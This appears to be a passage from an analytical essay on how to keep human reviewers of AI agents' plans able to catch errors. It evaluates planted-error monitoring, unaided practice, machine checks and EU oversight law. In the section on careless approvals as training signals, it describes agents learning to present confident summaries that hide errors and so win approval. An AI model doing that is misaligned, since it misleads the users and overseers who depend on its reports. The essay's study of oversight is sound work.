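When a user's sister reads the riskiest steps of an agent's plan, she can catch some of the errors he misses. Most users have no one to do this, and the last premise of the erosion argument is that nothing else will make up for a loss of judgement either. Many methods might, but researchers have tried only a few of them on people who review AI plans.

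| Measure | Problem it mainly addresses | Evidence so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a question about the plan before approving it | Over-trust | Tested on people reviewing AI plans, with unclear results | Time and irritation |
| Writing one's own plan first | Over-trust and lost skill | Related experiments on AI advice | Doing part of the work twice |
| Periodic prompts to review goals | Over-trust | Borrowed from brain-injury clinics | Interruptions that people may learn to ignore |
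| Regular unaided planning | Lost skill | Borrowed from aviation and industry | Slower work |
| Gradual withdrawal of support | Missed learning | Proposed for agents, with a clinical precedent | Slower work by novices |
| Rotation | Lost awareness, and lost skill if some of the work is unaided | Proposed | Time to hand over |
| Planted errors | None directly, but they measure the catch rate | Used in experiments, proposed for everyday work | Surveillance and wasted effort |
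| Machine checks | None directly, but fewer errors reach the user | Tested on agents, not on people working with them | Errors that nobody thought to check for |

### The case for supporting overseers

Mitchell and colleagues list most of these measures. They argue that companies rely on human oversight to make agents safe, but build and use agents in ways that make people worse at overseeing them. A user has to pursue her own goal, approve the agent's actions and foresee their consequences, often faster than she can read. They want developers to build agents that make users stop and think, and employers to provide breaks, training and practice.

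The inventory has six groups of measures: friction before approval, choosing which actions need a person's approval, monitoring how well people review, training, workload, and the design of the overseer's role. The design of the role gets little attention elsewhere. If a developer's bonus depends on how many features she releases, she has a reason to approve an agent's work quickly, and practice at planning won't remove it. Mitchell and colleagues would separate the two roles so that the person who approves the work doesn't gain from approving it.

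This position paper draws on other people's research and reports no experiment of its own, so it can't show that any of the measures helps people catch a larger share of agent errors. Its advice to combine several measures is sensible if each has a different weakness, but each one also adds to the demands on the user. A user who has to answer questions, take breaks and pass tests may switch to an agent that requires none of these.

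### Thinking before approving

A user can guard against over-trust by writing down her own plan before she sees the agent's. The woman planning a week in Italy might note that she wants a restful trip and that her father's surgeon decides on Friday whether he can fly. If the agent then proposes four cities and non-refundable flights, she can check the proposal against her notes. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this mainly to prevent anchoring, the tendency to agree with a suggestion seen before forming one's own view. Writing the plan should also give her some practice at planning. A complete plan would take most of the time the agent was meant to save, so a few lines about her aims and the most likely problems may be a better compromise.

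"Cognitive forcing functions" are features that make people think before they accept an AI's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that they reduced overreliance significantly more than explanations of the AI's recommendations did. But the systems people performed better with tended to be ones they liked and trusted less. The benefit was also greatest for people who enjoy demanding thought, so it may be smallest for those most inclined to approve a plan without reading it. The experiment tested advice on decisions, which is easier to compare with one's own answer than a twenty-step plan is.

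The closest test on plans is the writing experiment by Ghosh and colleagues. Before giving their verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step, another had to say which step was most critical and what would happen if it failed, and a third did both.

People who answered the assumptions question accepted faulty work significantly less often than those who answered the what-if question, but neither group differed significantly from people who were asked no question. The results therefore don't establish that asking a question helps people catch more errors than asking none, although the paper's abstract gives that impression.

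A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, conflicts with the raw results. It found that people who answered the assumptions question had less than half the odds of an accurate verdict, compared with those who had no question. But it also ranked the four groups in exactly the opposite order from the raw results, and showed people being more accurate on faulty plans, where the raw results showed them being less accurate. The analysis may have accidentally counted wrong verdicts as right ones, which would mean the assumptions question helped considerably. Otherwise, the question may have done harm. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is weak evidence either way.

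Participants found the what-if question more helpful, even though the people who answered it accepted more faulty work than any other group. A company that let its users choose between the two would probably end up with the wrong one.

Periodic prompts to review one's goals take less work, since the same short message suits any plan. In the clinical trials of "STOP" texts, the benefit was small and seemed to last only while the texts kept coming. An agent could keep sending prompts indefinitely, so the lack of a lasting benefit matters less here than it did for patients. The greater danger is that users will stop reading them.

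*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a way to limit this. The agent would carry out routine steps without interruption, but the user would have to give a reason or step in herself when a task is critical or the agent is uncertain. In the Italian example, the agent would book a refundable hotel without asking, but would ask her to justify buying the flights before Friday. This saves her attention for the steps that matter, provided the agent can tell which ones they are, because it won't ask about the lake ferry if it is confident but wrong.

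### Practising without the agent

These questions won't help a user who can no longer recognise an error. She needs practice, and the obvious way to get it is to plan some tasks herself. Bainbridge suggested in 1983 that plant operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that was impractical. Mitchell and colleagues also want people to do the underlying task regularly without AI.

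Users can make some plans by hand and still keep most of the time an agent saves. Suppose a plan takes five hours by hand and one hour with an agent, including the review. Ten plans take 50 hours by hand or 10 with the agent. If the user makes one of the ten by hand, the total is 14 hours, which keeps 90% of the saving. Nobody knows whether one in ten is enough to keep users able to catch the agent's errors. In the 1971 study of pilots who stopped flying, recall of procedures had deteriorated after four months, which suggests that practising once a year would be too rare for some skills.

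The US Federal Aviation Administration gave similar advice in 2013, when it encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand in suitable conditions. It was concerned that constant use of automation could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft in trouble. This was guidance, not the result of a trial. What people practise also matters. The Boeing 747 pilots' hand-flying had held up much better than their navigation, so a pilot who flies by hand while the computer still chooses the route is practising the skill that lasted better. Similarly, a traveller gets little practice at planning from booking her own hotels if the agent has already decided where she will stay each night.

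Tomašev and colleagues would build this practice into how work is assigned. Their system would occasionally give a person a task that an agent could do more efficiently, purely to maintain the person's skill. They also suggest that experts explain their verdicts or describe in advance how a plan might fail. For junior staff, the system would track what each person can do and assign tasks just beyond that level. An agent might supply a template and part of the solution at first, then less as the person improves.

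This gradual withdrawal addresses missed learning rather than lost skill. Memory clinics use a related method called vanishing cues, in which a therapist shortens a prompt step by step until the patient can answer without it. The pager trials can't show whether fading works better than stopping all at once, because the researchers didn't withdraw any of the pagers gradually. The tutoring chatbot in the Turkish mathematics trial is more encouraging, since its hints did pupils no detectable harm in the exam, but its designers limited the help from the start rather than fading it. Tomašev and colleagues report no test of their proposal, and employers would have to accept juniors spending hours on work that an agent could finish in minutes.

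Rotation could also provide practice if people alternate between doing a task with an agent and without one. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest moving people between different tasks and sharing long periods of oversight among several people. This should help with tiredness and wandering attention, but it may harm awareness because each newcomer has to learn what the agent has been doing. If that takes 20 minutes of a two-hour shift, the newcomer can't judge much for the first sixth of it. Rotation therefore seems better suited to many short, separate plans than to one long project.

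### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

An employer who adopts any of these measures can test whether it works by planting errors in the agent's plans and recording whether reviewers catch them. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors "canaries" and suggest that missing them could trigger a break, rotation or retraining for the reviewer. The test needs a safeguard that removes every planted error before the agent acts. Otherwise, the agent could book a real non-refundable flight because a reviewer missed a planted error.

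Suppose a company plants ten errors among the 200 plans that a developer reviews in three months, and she catches eight. Her estimated catch rate is 80%, but this is very imprecise. The table shows 95% confidence intervals for an 80% catch rate with different numbers of planted errors, assuming that each error is an independent test.

| Errors planted | Errors caught | Estimated catch rate | 95% confidence interval |
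|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 80% | 38% to 96% |
| 10 | 8 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 40 | 32 | 80% | 65% to 90% |
| 100 | 80 | 80% | 71% to 87% |

Ten planted errors therefore can't show whether she usually misses half the errors or hardly any. If the company retrains anyone who catches six or fewer, a developer whose true catch rate stays at 80% has a 12% chance of being sent for retraining each quarter, and a 40% chance of being sent at least once in a year. A developer whose true rate has dropped to 60% still has a 38% chance of passing each quarter. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 60% with a conventional significance test, the company would need about 80 planted errors before the drop and 80 after.

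Few individuals review enough plans for planted errors to give a reliable estimate of their own catch rate. Ten developers with ten planted errors each would give the company 100, enough for a useful estimate of the team's average. Planted errors are therefore much better for comparing two ways of arranging the work than for deciding which developer needs retraining.

The average can also hide failures to catch the errors that matter most. If two of the ten planted errors are missing steps and the developer misses only those two, she scores 80% while catching none of the errors that take the most foresight. The company should report each kind of error separately, which requires planting even more errors. It also has to count the sound plans she rejects.

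Planting errors also changes the performance it is meant to measure. If the agent makes one real error in 200 plans, planting ten more makes errors eleven times as common. People tend to miss rare things, so the developer may be more alert than she would be without the test. This helps as long as the planting continues, but her score will overstate how well people catch errors when none are planted.

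Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge staff performance. They also warn that a measure can lose its value once people aim for it. Developers who know that some errors are planted may learn what those errors look like and search only for them.

### Machine checks and the errors they leave

An automatic check could make up for lost skill without restoring it. Suppose an agent makes ten errors in a hundred plans. A practised user who catches 80% of them misses two. If an automatic check removes six of the ten before the user sees the plans, four remain. A user who is out of practice and catches only 60% of those misses 1.6 on average, so slightly fewer errors get through than before, even though the user's judgement has eroded.

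This calculation is right only if the remaining errors are as easy to spot as the original ten, which is doubtful because automatic checks tend to remove the obvious ones. If the user catches only 30% of the remaining errors, 2.8 get through, which is more than the practised user missed alone. In this example, the check makes up for her lost skill only if she still catches at least half of the errors it leaves.

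The assumed 60% is close to the rate at which agents detected their own wrong solutions in the experiment on computer terminal tasks. A separate checker with a current timetable might do much better. The experiment did not measure how well people found the remaining errors, which determines whether the fourth premise holds for a given arrangement. A machine check may also make users less careful if they assume it has found every error.

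### When careless approvals become training signals

Developers commonly train language models on human feedback and often judge agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users object. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this could turn poor oversight into a feedback loop. If a tired user approves a plan she hasn't read properly, the developer's system records the approval as a success, and training then favours similar plans.

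Suppose an agent can present the same plan in full detail or as a short, confident summary. Users reject 20% of the detailed versions because they find errors in them, but only 5% of the summaries, because the same errors are harder to see. Training that rewards approval will favour the summaries. Users will then have less to examine and will approve plans more carelessly, which makes their approvals an even worse training signal. This can happen without any developer intending it or any user losing skill.

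Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a potential loop and do not demonstrate it in a deployed agent. They cite research that found people preferred and trusted AI models that were too quick to agree with them. The mechanism is plausible wherever approval counts as success. But developers can also train agents on whether the code runs or the booking goes through, which doesn't depend on how carefully anyone read the plan.

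They propose checking approvals against an independent measure of how well people are overseeing. Planted errors could provide one. If users caught 80% of planted errors in detailed plans and 50% in summaries, the developer would know to give approvals of summaries less weight. Because this compares groups, the developer could pool errors from many users and avoid most of the problem with small numbers.

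### Whether the skill is worth preserving

One objection to Mitchell and colleagues' position is that agents have modest effects on people's minds, which will fade as people adapt, as happened with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while it works. This is a good answer. People may also fail to adapt because they learn how far to trust a tool by seeing its mistakes, and a traveller who uses an AI agent twice a year sees few of them.

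The rest of the reply is weaker. It cites people's own reports of losing focus and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but neither measures whether people catch fewer errors. There is little evidence that AI causes lasting skill loss, so the objection that researchers have overstated the effects is stronger than Mitchell and colleagues allow. There is better evidence that using AI can keep people from learning a skill, and adaptation won't help people who never learned it.

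Others object that better tools and more transparent agents will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that explanations help only if people engage with them, and can increase trust in a wrong answer. The study of people overseeing a web-browsing agent supports this point, because an improved display did not make people meaningfully more accurate. The point applies less to automatic checks, which remove errors whether or not anyone is paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues include such checks in their own inventory, so the disagreement is about how much the checks can cover.

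The most ambitious objection is that better-aligned AI will make human oversight obsolete. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this assumes advances nobody has demonstrated, and that current rules require oversight anyway. The point about rules is not very persuasive, since a law can require something useless. A better reply is that alignment doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes. An agent that reliably tries to do what its user wants can still rely on an outdated ferry timetable, and it can't plan for a restful week if the user never mentioned wanting one.

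Even so, a more modest version of the objection seems right. If an agent makes one serious error in 10,000 plans and each review takes ten minutes, people spend nearly 1,700 hours reviewing for every error they could catch. That is far too long for hotel bookings, though perhaps not for doses of a dangerous drug. As agents improve, it will make sense to let some planning skills fade and focus on preserving those that protect people from expensive or irreversible mistakes.

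Delegation may also help people preserve their judgement. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, treat judgement as a limited resource that tiredness and overload can deplete. They imagine a military commander who can handle the current threats but would be overwhelmed if the enemy opened another front. By letting a system analyse surveillance data or intercept incoming missiles, she can save her judgement for decisions that need it more. If she refuses all such help, she may make worse decisions about everything.

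This argument is conceptual, with no experiment behind it, and laboratory evidence on whether people use freed attention well is mixed. It also concerns only the short term. Delegation may well leave the commander with better judgement this afternoon but, if she delegates every day for years, less practice to draw on later. Wood and Rebera hold that people develop good judgement through experience, and that a veteran uses less of it on each decision than a novice. They also say she should prefer more predictable systems or human help where she can, and keep opaque systems away from people who can't judge their own limits.

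The two positions are easiest to reconcile for experts, who can delegate routine work and keep some difficult planning for themselves. This is harder for novices because, as Tomašev and colleagues point out, the narrow, repetitive tasks that people are most likely to give to agents are often how juniors become experts. An organisation that delegates all of these tasks may preserve its seniors' judgement but have nobody to replace them when they leave.

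### What EU law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act deals with human oversight in Article 14. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, a system must enable its overseers to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
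- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it to a safe stop.

For certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some law enforcement and border uses.

These rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and set 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. The Annex III rules had been due to start on 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act Timeline 2026 R2* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for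 public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Article 14 mostly covers what a system must make possible, and little of it concerns how capable the overseers are. The European Commission's *Article 26* page addresses this more directly, requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. An employer could reasonably read "necessary competence" as a reason to schedule unaided practice, but neither provision mentions practice or a minimum rate of catching errors. Being aware of automation bias also doesn't guarantee that an overseer will resist it.

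A broader duty already applies to companies that provide AI or use it professionally. The Act originally required them to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. Since July 2026 it has required only that they take measures to support AI literacy, partly because the stricter duty burdened smaller firms. An agent that plans private holidays is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the law will probably not help the traveller who approves its bookings to stay able to check them.
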